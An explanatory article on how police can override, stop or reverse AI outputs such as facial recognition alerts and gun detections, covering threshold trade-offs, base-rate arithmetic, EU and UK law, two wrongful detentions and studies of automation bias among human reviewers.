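# Overriding, stopping and reversing AI decisions in policing

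## How an AI output becomes a police action

Police forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to suggest who is in a photograph, spot wanted people in crowds, read number plates, locate gunfire, estimate who is likely to offend and draft reports. Some of the results are wrong and can lead officers to stop, search or arrest an innocent person. The officer who receives a wrong result may notice the mistake and disregard it, or a supervisor may switch the system off before it produces more errors. If neither happens, the police or a court can release the person, correct the file and pay compensation. How much these measures help depends largely on how far the error has spread before someone notices it.

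An *output* is whatever the software gives the police, such as a list of similar faces, an alert, a risk score or a page of draft text. The software need not be sophisticated. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026) adopts a definition of AI that includes machine-based systems of varying autonomy that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. According to the US Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024), most of the AI then used in the justice system was conventional statistics, such as regression models.

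### The systems in use

In a face search after a crime, investigators run a picture, often a still from a surveillance camera, against a database of known faces. The software returns *candidates*, people whose stored photographs resemble the one searched. A candidate is a lead, not an identification. The FBI's database covers more than 67 million arrest photographs.

In live facial recognition, police first put pictures of the people they are looking for on a *watchlist*, then point cameras at a street. When a passing face resembles a listed one closely enough, the system raises an *alert*. The *Live Facial Recognition* page of the Metropolitan Police, which covers most of London, also lists an operator-initiated version for officers who decide they need to take an image themselves. Number-plate readers check vehicles against a watchlist. They can misread a character, and even a correct reading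 will mislead officers if the watchlist entry is out of date.

Gunshot detectors use microphones to pick up a bang and estimate where it came from, and weapon detectors scan video for objects shaped like a gun. Neither identifies a person, so whoever is there when the police arrive bears the consequences.

Risk scores lead to police action more slowly. Some forecast who is likely to commit a crime or become the victim of one. The Department of Justice notes that some agencies have moved away from forecasts about individuals, citing limited value and privacy concerns. Related tools estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. Report-drafting tools turn a recording or notes into a narrative that an officer is supposed to correct and sign, so the errors to look for are false statements in the text.

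### One alert, from camera to file

In most face recognition systems, software finds a face in the image, isolates it and converts it into a set of numbers called a *template*. It then compares that template with stored ones and gives each pair a similarity score.

Poor images make the later steps less reliable. *Principles for Responsible AI Innovation* (2024), guidance from INTERPOL and the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI, puts the accuracy of certain systems above 99% in ideal conditions and below 80% with side views or low-quality webcams. Accuracy also varies by location, even in good light. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), from Britain's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, tested one live system on footage from five real police deployments in 2022, during which 401 recruits (police cadets,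 and people from acting and extras agencies) walked repeatedly past the cameras. At the same setting, the software recognised them on 84% of their walks on one day at Oxford Street and on 93% at Piccadilly Circus.

The system then compares the score with a *threshold*, the value above which it reports a match. A live system needs a threshold because without one every passer-by would set off an alert. A search using a stored photograph can work without one. Some systems return a fixed number of candidates instead, so they produce names even when the right person is not in the database.

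Police officers follow up facial recognition alerts, and even a correct alert may lead to very little. *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (Reuters, 2026) describes an alert in Victoria, central London. The system signalled a possible match to an officer in a control van, and colleagues nearby approached a man, questioned him briefly and let him go. The police later said the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant. *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the Metropolitan Police's running log of live deployments, lists 15 alerts for Tooting Broadway on 26 March, all marked as true. They led to two arrests, one other outcome and 12 cases of no action.

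Reviewers may also miss a wrong alert because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In 2024 the Metropolitan Police's system misidentified Shaun Thompson, a community worker. The South West Londoner reported that officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded scans of his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents. He and the campaign group Big Brother Watch took the force to court, but the High Court ruled in April 2026 that its scanning of faces in public did not breach human rights or privacy law, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*.

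The last step is the record. Most passers-by should leave almost none, since the force deletes the image of any face that matches nobody on the watchlist. Its policy is also to compile each watchlist less than 24 hours before a deployment and delete it straight afterwards, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion*. This is the force's own account of its own rules. Alerts do leave a record, and the National Physical Laboratory points out that a false alert may log the listed person as present at a place where he never was. The statistics can also be wrong. The deployment log gives a false alert rate of 0.00008% for Uxbridge on 1 October 2026, but one false alert among 12,308 faces is 0.008%, a hundred times as much.

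Risk scores and drafted reports are records from the moment the software produces them, and they remain on file unless somebody decides to remove them.

### What a threshold trades away

No threshold is simply correct. Raising it reduces *false positives* (outputs that wrongly point to a person or thing), but the system then misses more of the people the police are looking for. Lowering it has the opposite effects.

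The National Physical Laboratory measured how the threshold affects both false alerts and correct matches. In roughly 4,000 walks past the cameras, raising the threshold from 45 to 63 cut the number of false alerts from 48 to none. It also reduced the share of walks on which the system recognised a listed person from 93.8% to 83.1%. Threshold scales differ between products, so the Metropolitan Police's minimum of 0.64 on NEC's NeoFace software can't be compared directly with a setting of 55 on Corsight's. A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts. The laboratory used a list of 180,000 pictures to make errors frequent enough to count, and expects a list a tenth as long to give about a tenth as many false alerts.

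At threshold 45, with the long list, 3.52% of walks by Black participants set off a false alert, compared with 0.12% for White participants. The gap was statistically significant at thresholds of 50 and below. At 55, only seven false alerts remained, all on three people: an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. The laboratory classed the system as equitable at that setting because the differences were no longer significant. This is fair under its criteria, but seven false alerts were unlikely to reveal a difference even if there was one. A force that lowers its threshold also changes who gets stopped by mistake. The Metropolitan Police's live system, which uses different software, falsely flagged ten people in the year to September 2025. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that eight of them were Black. Officers did not stop four of the ten, which is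 consistent with a reviewer having caught the error.

Police on the street see only the false alerts in the trade-off between false alerts and missed matches. The deployment log counts false alerts, but it can hardly count the people on the watchlist who walked past unnoticed. Measuring how many the system misses requires a test with known participants.

### Why a tiny error rate can mean many wrong alerts

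Suppose cameras scan 100,000 faces, 10 of which belong to people on the watchlist. If the system raises one false alert for every 10,000 faces and finds all 10 listed people (a generous assumption), the police receive 10 correct alerts and about 10 false ones. About half of the alerts are wrong, even though the error rate per face is 0.01%.

The arithmetic is general. Let *N* be the number of faces, *L* the number of listed people among them, *f* the false alert rate for everyone else and *t* the share of listed people whom the system finds. Then

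share of alerts that are wrong = *f*(*N* − *L*) / [*f*(*N* − *L*) + *tL*].

The result depends mainly on *L*, the base rate. With the same software and crowd, about 91% of alerts would be wrong if one listed person were present, and about 9% if 100 were.

Putting the National Physical Laboratory's estimates for an 18,000-picture watchlist into the same imaginary crowd, with its 10 listed people, shows what the threshold does to an officer's chances:

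| Threshold | Listed people found | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 9.4 | about 120 | 93% |
| 50 | 9.2 | about 53 | 85% |
| 55 | 8.9 | about 18 | 66% |
| 60 | 8.7 | about 5 | 37% |

Moving from 55 to 60 removes a dozen false alerts and finds, on average, a quarter of one fewer listed person. That looks worthwhile, but the last row is based on only two false alerts in the test. The laboratory cites guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for policing in England and Wales, as suggesting a false alert rate below 1 in 1,000 in most operational scenarios. The setting of 45 exceeds that rate, and the other three fall below it. At exactly 1 in 1,000, the imaginary crowd would produce 100 false alerts and at most 10 correct ones.

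The British Transport Police, who police the railways, scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology, but the trade press reports similar results. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) puts the later total at more than 500,000 faces, one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition, at a cost of £320,000. In Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police scanned 470,000 faces over six months, also with one false alert, and made 173 arrests. Both systems had similarly low error rates per face, but presumably far more people on the watchlist walked past the cameras in Croydon.

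A published "false alert rate" means little unless the reader knows what the police divided false alerts by. The Metropolitan Police's log uses the number of faces scanned. At Cricklewood on 3 August 2026, one alert in six was false, but the log records a rate of 0.028% because the cameras scanned 3,500 faces. The South West Londoner reported that the force's rate fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, and those figures can only be shares of alerts. The share of alerts that are false is the useful figure for the person deciding whether to approach someone.

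### Where people stand in the chain

INTERPOL and UNICRI describe three arrangements for human control, which can all be used in one deployment. With a *human-in-the-loop*, a person can intervene at every decision cycle, as the officer in the control van can with each alert. This may be too burdensome in some settings. The alternative is a *human-on-the-loop*, where people intervene while designing the system and while monitoring it in use, but do not approve every result. A supervisor who follows the day's tally of false alerts has this role. A *human-in-command* oversees the system's overall activity, including its effects on groups of people and on legal obligations, and decides when and how to use it. One such decision was to place cameras at the approaches to a march in London in May 2026, the first live use at a protest.

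The two organisations say that software that makes and carries out decisions with nobody watching over it or stepping in is "generally not recommended" for police, because its decisions can directly affect people's lives. They add that a human in any of the three positions needs a proper understanding of the system and enough independence to use it. This guidance has no legal force, and "generally" allows exceptions. Some police work is already close to fully automated. Software compares full sets of fingerprints with little help, often with no examiner involved unless the prints will be used as evidence in a prosecution, whereas a trained examiner usually reviews partial prints from a crime scene.

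Warren and colleagues cite a five-step scale of autonomy, from level 0, where the user makes every decision and the AI is a tool, to level 4, where the system works with no human intervention. Live facial recognition is low on this scale when it comes to stopping people, since an officer has to make the stop. But one decision, discarding every face below the threshold, is fully automatic. Because reviewers see only the alerts, they can correct false positives but never learn of the matches the system missed.

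### Where each intervention acts

An *override* is a human decision that replaces or cancels an output and affects what the police do. It normally comes between the alert and the action, and applies to only one output. For example, if the officer in the van rejects the match, nobody approaches the man, but the next alert arrives as before. A *stop* halts the system itself, or one use of it. It prevents further outputs from the same faulty camera, list or setting, but doesn't affect outputs that officers have already acted on. A *reversal* undoes a decision and its effects, so it applies after the police have acted, to the detention and the record.

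An override had to come before officers detained Thompson, or at the latest when he produced his documents. Switching off the cameras afterwards would have protected the next person, but Thompson's only remedy by then was reversal. That could correct any police records of the encounter but could not undo the half hour he lost. Some wrongful police actions can be undone much more fully than others.

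## What counts as overriding an AI output

Article 14(4)(d) of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, lists four ways a person may depart from a system's output. It applies to *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes many police tools. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must deliver these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output. (The next point adds a stop button.) The Act does not define the four acts separately, but their ordinary meanings differ in ways that matter to the police.

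An investigator whose only picture of a suspect is a blurred still, taken from the side, may decide *not to use* face search, so there is no output to correct. An officer *disregards* an output by giving it no weight in his own decision, but a colleague who sees the same alert may still act on it. To *override* an output is to replace it with a human decision that the colleague must also follow. *Reversing* an output happens after it has taken effect, for example when a supervisor withdraws a wrong risk score that officers have already used to plan home visits. In this article, reversal applies only to the output, and withdrawing the score does not undo the visits.

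When only one person receives an AI output, disregarding it has the same effect as overriding it. But a second recipient may still act on it, so the definition of an override includes its effect on what the police do. A reviewer who privately concludes that the software is wrong does not protect anyone if a patrol has already set off. An override can also increase suspicion, as when an officer raises a low risk score, though an agency may permit changes in only one direction.

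Someone who changes the result without authority, or hides having done so, is using a *workaround*, which is not one of the four acts. An officer is working around the system if the force's own face search gives him no useful candidates and he then runs the picture through a consumer app on his phone. So is one who deletes a watchlist entry to silence a nuisance alert, or who enters a false reason because the form won't accept the true one. He may well be right about the facts, but his colleagues cannot see or check what he did, and whoever maintains the software never learns of the fault. A proper override should leave a record of who made it and why. If officers often resort to workarounds, the authorised route is probably too slow or too awkward.

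### Two people for a face match

The Act sets a stricter rule for *remote biometric identification* (recognising people from their faces, voices or similar traits without their active involvement). Under Article 14(5), the *deployer* (the body using the system, such as a police force) may not act or decide on the basis of an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

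Article 14(4)(d) of the EU AI Act gives a person the means to object, but a wrong match can still go ahead if that person says nothing. Under Article 14(5), police cannot act on a match unless people confirm it.

How much the second person adds depends on how separately the two of them work. Suppose each reviewer would wrongly confirm a particular false match with probability *p*. If their errors are independent, the chance that both confirm it is *p*². If their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance is

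*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 30%, two independent reviewers let through 9% of false matches. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, which is easy to imagine when both look at the same blurred picture, they let through about 20%. If the second reviewer copies the first, the figure returns to 30% and the second review stops no additional false matches. These numbers are invented, but they show why the rule's benefit depends mostly on the reviewers working separately. Requiring two confirmations also rejects more correct matches, since two independent reviewers who each confirm 90% of correct matches will jointly confirm only 81%.

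The article exempts systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum from the two-person check where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though wrong matches can do the most damage there. A police force is therefore bound by the check unless a law exempts it. Going by the wording, a force could not exempt itself just because it finds the check a nuisance. An exempt force would still need a system that its overseers can override, because the exception covers only the two-person check.

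### Which systems, and from when

Whether Article 14 applies to a tool depends largely on Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, so it does not cover every tool that can send armed officers to someone's location. The European Commission's *Biometrics* includes in that list a system that identifies a burglary suspect from a private security camera's picture, but excludes a stadium-entrance face check that people must actively step in front of. The Commission's *Law Enforcement* includes tools that estimate a detained person's risk of reoffending, but excludes number-plate readers, gunshot detectors and software that looks for weapons, because these look for vehicles, sounds or objects and do not profile or identify people.

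The examples in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The duties for Annex III systems, including Article 14, also do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators fast-tracked it to beat the original deadline. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also gives the December 2027 date.

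Under the text of the Omnibus on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market or in service on that date only if their design later changes significantly. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. So a police force could buy a face search system today, keep its design the same, and run it for almost four years before Article 14 required anyone to be able to override it.

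### Automated decisions under data protection law

An older European rule, Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive (the EU's data protection law for police and prosecutors), already applies but covers much less. It concerns decisions based *solely* on automated processing. The text, published on the UK's legislation website as *CHAPTER II Principles* (2020), requires member states to prohibit such decisions if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A state may authorise exceptions by law, with safeguards that include at least the right to obtain human intervention. Decisions that use especially sensitive data also need suitable protective measures.

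The rule is difficult to rely on because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A live facial recognition alert leads to a stop only when an officer approaches someone, so the police can nearly always point to a human decision. If officers simply follow every alert, the rule gives the people they stop very little protection.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the old police rules with sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider, among other things, how far *profiling* (automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour) produced the decision. A nominal human signature should therefore not be enough to avoid the rules.

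The same reform relaxed the rules on when police may take significant decisions by solely automated means. Previously they could do so only if the law required or authorised it. That restriction now covers only decisions based wholly or partly on sensitive processing, which includes using biometric data to identify someone, and the person's explicit consent can also permit these decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, confirms in *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* that police may now take solely automated decisions in more circumstances.

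The law requires the force to tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards do not apply where an exemption is necessary to avoid prejudicing the investigation or prosecution of crime, or for certain other reasons. The force must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, but the person affected may not know there was anything to contest.

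The definition of "meaningful" involvement is still fairly open. Ministers can settle particular cases through regulations, which Parliament must approve. The regulator's guidance on the old rule, ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, is under review because of the new Act, but its test is sensible. It requires careful analysis of all the available input and output data, "rather than just a token review", by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

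### What a reviewer needs

These legal texts mostly describe the person who reviews the output. That person needs the *authority* to reject it without asking permission and the *competence* to judge it, which for a face match includes knowing how easily two strangers can look alike in a poor photograph. Article 14(5) of the AI Act contains both requirements, and Article 26(2) similarly requires deployers of all high-risk systems to choose overseers with competence, training and authority. The reviewer also needs *information*, including the two pictures, the reason for the watchlist entry and any evidence against the match. Someone who sees only the words "possible match" can accept or reject them, but has no grounds for doing either.

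The setting must also give the reviewer enough *time*, or at least have a default that does no harm if time runs out. After a face match on a busy street, he may have only seconds before the person is out of sight. If the patrol acts unless he objects, he has in practice approved every alert he was too slow to read.

A reviewer also needs a *usable alternative*. One who doubts a gun alert but cannot check the live camera feed may send the police anyway, because the only other option is to do nothing about a possible gun. The reviewer must also face *no penalty for dissent*, which can exist even without a hostile boss. If reviewers must justify in writing each alert they reject but not those they accept, accepting is easier, and a reviewer who rejects a correct alert will be blamed personally, while one who accepts a wrong alert can blame the software.

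The last condition is *delivery*. The decision has to reach everyone who might act on the output, before they act, in unambiguous words. The provisions on reviewers barely address this. A reviewer can have full "meaningful human involvement" and the ability to override under Article 14(4)(d) even if the decision never reaches officers on the street.

A police force can check some of these conditions from paperwork, such as who has authority and who attended the training, but others need a trial. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper on Article 14, describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. Delivery needs an experiment, though a basic one is cheap. The force can announce a drill, send a false alert, cancel it, and see who still picks up the phone.

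### Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, aged 16, was holding a crisp packet while he waited for a lift home after football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert, a system that searches video from the school's cameras for guns, flagged the packet as a possible weapon.

Omnilert's alerts are supposed to go through a person. Trained safety staff in the school system's central office look at the image and either validate the alert, in which case they notify the police, or cancel it, in which case nobody does anything more. The school system and the county police gave this sequence in a joint statement, printed in the East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun*:

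| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Three reviewers examine the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

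Police drew their guns, handcuffed Allen and searched him.

The reviewers did their job well and took at most about two minutes. They were two senior school safety officials and a safe schools facilitator with the county police, so someone in the police department already knew there was no gun. The principal called 11 minutes after the cancellation, and the first patrol arrived six minutes after the call.

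However, the alert had also gone to the principal. The joint statement says other administrators receive alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes", meaning they are not supposed to act on them. Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun* (2025) reports that a school system spokesperson acknowledged the principal did not at first know of the cancellation. If the system sends both notices, as the statement indicates, either the cancellation did not reach her or she had not taken it in when she made the call.

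The information also changed before it reached the first officer. The computer alert was about an object and had been cancelled, but the officer heard a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. An officer who hears that has no reason to suspect a software error and could reasonably draw a gun.

The reviewers' decision therefore does not meet the definition of an override. It cancelled the output within the safety office, which did not call the police, but it did not affect what the police did. The principal's call was not quite a workaround either. She bypassed the authorised route, but apparently because she believed the alert was still active, and few people would want a principal to withhold a report of a gun.

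School officials and an Omnilert spokesperson told The Banner, a Baltimore news organisation, that the technology had worked as intended. The company blamed the lighting and other features of the image, which it declined to release. Allen, who said the police had shown him the image, thought it looked like a bag of chips. The claim that the technology worked as intended is defensible if "the technology" means the detector, since a detector that sends doubtful images to a human will sometimes flag harmless objects. The claim is much weaker if the term includes the part of the system that sent an unreviewed gun alert to people who had no role in reviewing it.

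Afterward, the school system said it would add reminders about Omnilert notices to its annual safety training, and told administrators to contact one of two named executives if they had concerns. The police said they would remind school resource officers of the after-hours procedure. None of the announced steps changed who receives alerts or when.

### Jason Killinger in Reno

In September 2023 Jason Killinger was leaving the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, when security staff stopped him. The casino's facial recognition system had matched him to a man banned for falling asleep on the premises. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* gives the fullest account of what happened next. It relies mostly on court documents from Killinger's lawsuit, so parts of it present only one side's case.

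The casino called the police, who sent a recently recruited officer, Richard Jager. Killinger carried several identity documents, including a Nevada driving licence with his photograph, and they showed a different name from the banned man's. Jager noticed the contradiction and phoned his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger so that the police could check his fingerprints. Jager replied that he suspected Killinger of conspiring with someone at the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues licences.

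That reply shows that Jager had already accepted the match. The licence was the best available evidence that the software was wrong, but he treated it as evidence of a second crime. He was choosing between an ordinary software error and a plot to corrupt state officials for the benefit of a man whose known offence was falling asleep. Anyone who reasons like this cannot override an output, because they treat everything that contradicts the software as further evidence against the suspect.

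Several of the conditions for an override were present. Jager had the contradictory information, time to make a phone call, and an easy alternative, since Killinger was on his way out when security stopped him and letting him leave would have ended any trespass. But competence was missing, because the department had no policy on facial recognition, and Jager said that its custom was to accept matches from reputable businesses as identification. City lawyers' filings suggest that the police thought the casino's software "so reliable" that they asked the casino for help with their own suspects.

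It is less clear whether he had the authority. An officer can normally decline to arrest someone, but a newcomer who has just asked his sergeant for instructions would find it hard to ignore them. Consulting the sergeant may not have been much of a second check, because the sergeant decided over the phone, apparently without seeing the documents, and proposed to settle the question of identity after the arrest.

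Killinger says he spent several hours in handcuffs and needed treatment for his shoulder. According to his amended complaint, Jager testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened, because a face match needs corroborating evidence from outside the software and he had none. Jager has since had training and says he would act differently. The casino settled, and in late March the judge allowed Killinger to add the city as a defendant over its failure to train officers. The suit alleges thousands of similar arrests, but the court has not established that they happened.

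### The argument that a human can always override it

Defenders of police AI often answer worries about errors by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Before the police act on a wrong output, a person with the power to override it examines it.
2. That person has information showing that the output is wrong.
3. The person therefore decides against the output.
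4. The decision reaches everyone who might act on the output, in time, and they follow it.
5. So the police do not act on wrong outputs.

The conclusion follows if the four premises hold. But the claim that a human *can* override the system supports little more than the first premise, and the other three are about what people actually do.

In the Kenwood case, only the fourth premise fails. Competent people looked at the right picture and reached the right answer, but the principal did not know their answer when she picked up the phone. In the Reno case, the third premise fails. Jager and his sergeant both knew that the documents contradicted the match, but neither of them decided against it, so there was no cancellation to pass on.

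A human can fail to stop many wrong outputs even when each step in an override is fairly reliable. If each of the four steps works 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones have worked, the human stops about 66% of wrong outputs (0.9⁴) and about a third get through. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why improving the reviewer's judgment, the focus of many proposals, has limited value if the later steps don't improve too.

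European regulators do not accept human involvement as a reason for lighter rules. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk. The supplier and the user of a high-risk system must provide it.

It is largely true that better procedure would have prevented both incidents. At Kenwood the existing procedure would have been enough if everyone had followed it, and in Reno a short training session seems to have changed Jager's mind. Both cases are also known because something went wrong, whereas reporters have no story when a reviewer quietly rejects a bad match. The two failures therefore show that the conclusion is sometimes false, but not how often.

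This reply still supports the main point, because if good procedure makes the system safe, the mere presence of someone who can override it does not. "Better procedure" also includes some weak remedies. In Reno, the procedure of asking a supervisor led to the arrest. An annual reminder works only if a principal remembers, with a gun alert on her screen, which notices are for action and which are for awareness. A rule built into the alert itself would rely less on her memory.

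### Rules for sending and cancelling alerts

The Kenwood case suggests that a cancellation should go to everyone who received the original alert, through the same channel and at least as prominently. Preferably it should replace the alert on the screen, so that nobody can read the alert without seeing that it was cancelled. The system must therefore track who received the alert, including anyone who got it second-hand. At Kenwood, the principal's call to the resource officer and the officer's call to the precinct each added people whom no automatic cancellation would have reached. Anyone passing on an alert should therefore also say where it came from and whether a reviewer has validated it. Hearing "Unreviewed software alert, object may be a gun" would have prepared the arriving officers for a very different encounter.

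Sending a cancellation is not enough, since Kenwood's administrators were already supposed to receive them. Recipients should have to acknowledge each cancellation, and someone in the safety office should telephone anyone who has not done so within a minute or two. At Kenwood, there were 11 minutes to make that call.

The third rule is that nobody should act on an unvalidated alert. The simplest way to enforce it is to withhold the alert from everyone except the reviewers until they have decided. But if the gun is real, people inside the building lose the time that the review takes. At Kenwood that was no more than two minutes, which is a long time in a shooting. A school could instead send the alert at once with a clear "under review" label, so that staff can lock a door but know not to summon armed officers based on the alert alone. The rule should not apply to a teacher who sees a gun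 herself. She should call the police immediately, whatever the software reports, because she is acting on what she saw.

The first two rules would not have helped Killinger. The third would have helped only if validation requires more than a senior person's agreement. A match from a casino should count as unvalidated until a trained officer has personally compared the photographs and addressed any contradictory evidence. A supervisor should hear what the documents show before giving instructions by phone. If the contradiction remains, the officer should treat the match as unconfirmed and look for an explanation before making an arrest.

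## Whether reviewers reject wrong outputs

Requiring someone to validate each alert protects people only if the reviewer can tell a wrong output from a right one. Psychologists have tested this ability repeatedly, mostly with photographs of faces and mostly on volunteers, not police officers. Participants made many mistakes unaided, and seeing the software's answer shifted their judgements towards it, even when it was wrong.

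### Automation bias and selective rejection

Automation bias can take two forms. A reviewer may follow the output despite contrary evidence in front of him, as Officer Jager did with the driving licence in Reno, or he may stop looking for evidence because the system has already produced an answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which university students in a simulated flight task did both. They followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

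In *selective rejection*, the reviewer overrides readily, but mainly when outputs clash with what he already believes. An officer who thinks a man is dangerous may accept a high risk score without question and raise a low one. This improves the results if his beliefs are well founded, but if they are prejudices, his overrides reintroduce the errors that the software was supposed to avoid. Anyone who only counts his overrides will then mistake him for a careful reviewer.

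The same reviewer is likely to defer to the software about two strangers' faces, on which he has no prior opinion, and to resist it about a family he has visited six times.

### Why the override rate proves little

Suppose two teams each review 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and each team overrides 100.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong outputs rejected, out of 100 | 90 | 5 |
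| Right outputs rejected, out of 900 | 10 | 95 |
| Share of wrong outputs rejected | 90% | 5% |
| Share of right outputs wrongly rejected | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Wrong outputs left for the police to act on | 10 | 95 |

Team B would have caught twice as many errors by drawing its 100 overrides out of a hat.

If *q* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewers reject and *m* the share of right outputs that they wrongly reject, then

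override rate = *qd* + (1 − *q*)*m*.

Many combinations of *d*, the share of wrong outputs rejected, and *m*, the share of correct outputs rejected, give the same overall rejection rate. A rate near zero could mean that the software is excellent or that the reviewer never checks the outputs. The two shares need to appear together, because a reviewer can reject every wrong output by rejecting everything. If *d* and *m* are equal, the reviewer is no better than chance at telling wrong outputs from correct ones.

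To calculate either share, someone has to know which outputs were wrong. Researchers know because they choose the photographs.

### Picking a face from a list

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues tested staff at the Australian Passport Office on a task that closely resembled their own work. Each participant saw a photograph above eight candidates, nearly all of whom the software had picked from over a million passport pictures. They had 18 seconds to choose the matching candidate or decide that there was none. Half of the lists contained an older picture of the right person.

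The 24 passport officers who routinely checked such lists were right 48.1% of the time. A comparison group of 48 untrained students and members of the public scored 47.6%. The officers averaged eight years in the job, but length of service made no difference. Seven specialist examiners scored 69.1%. They missed as many true matches as everyone else but picked the wrong person less often, which is more useful if the next step is an arrest.

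Wrong matches are hard for reviewers to reject partly because the software searches a huge database and returns the strangers who look most like the person in the picture. *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images* cites recent work suggesting that newer algorithms make the review harder, because the wrong candidates they return are more plausible.

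Passport photographs are also much better quality than most surveillance stills. But the participants had 18 seconds, while a detective with a candidate list can take hours.

### How a displayed answer shifts judgment

An alert shows the officer that the software has matched two faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how such information affects people's own judgement. They gave 376 volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper and asked how certain they were that each pair showed one person. Some volunteers saw only the faces, while others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", supposedly by a computer or another human.

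When the two faces belonged to different people, volunteers wrongly called them the same 25% of the time if the pair was labelled "same", 17% if it was labelled "different" and 19% if it had no label. Whether the label supposedly came from a person or a computer hardly mattered, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications than a computer's.

The labels might have distracted people from the faces, or they might have changed how much resemblance people required. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgments, separates the two. Let *H* be the share of same-person pairs that a group calls "same", *F* the share of different-person pairs that it calls "same", and *z* the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Then

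sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and criterion *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

Sensitivity measures how well people tell matching pairs of faces from non-matching ones, and the criterion measures how much resemblance they require before saying "same". Sensitivity was 1.24 under "same" labels and 1.38 under "different" labels, a difference within the margin of error. The criterion was 0.05 under "same" labels and 0.27 under "different" labels, a difference larger than the margin of error. So the volunteers could tell the faces apart about as well under either label, but they required less resemblance when the label was "same". Telling reviewers to look harder may therefore do little, since these volunteers were apparently already looking carefully.

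Telling reviewers to ignore the software may not help much. In an experiment in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018), participants followed on-screen labels even when the researchers had told them to disregard the labels.

### Catching the rare mistake of a good system

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) came closer to the reviewer's job. Its 129 online participants looked at a pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds, gave their own answer, then saw the system's answer and gave a final one. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

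Participants' accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9% once they had seen the system's answer, but the system alone would have scored 92.3%. On the pairs the system got wrong, participants' accuracy fell because some who had been right changed their minds.

The published counts allow a rough estimate of how often participants rejected wrong and right outputs. The system was wrong in 774 of 10,062 judgments. Participants seem to have answered about 345 of those correctly at first, then switched to the wrong answer in 138. That leaves about 207 wrong outputs that they rejected, or roughly 27%. The same arithmetic suggests that they rejected about 17% of the right outputs. Close to nine in ten of their rejections were therefore mistakes, although their override rate of nearly 18% would look like vigilance in an annual report.

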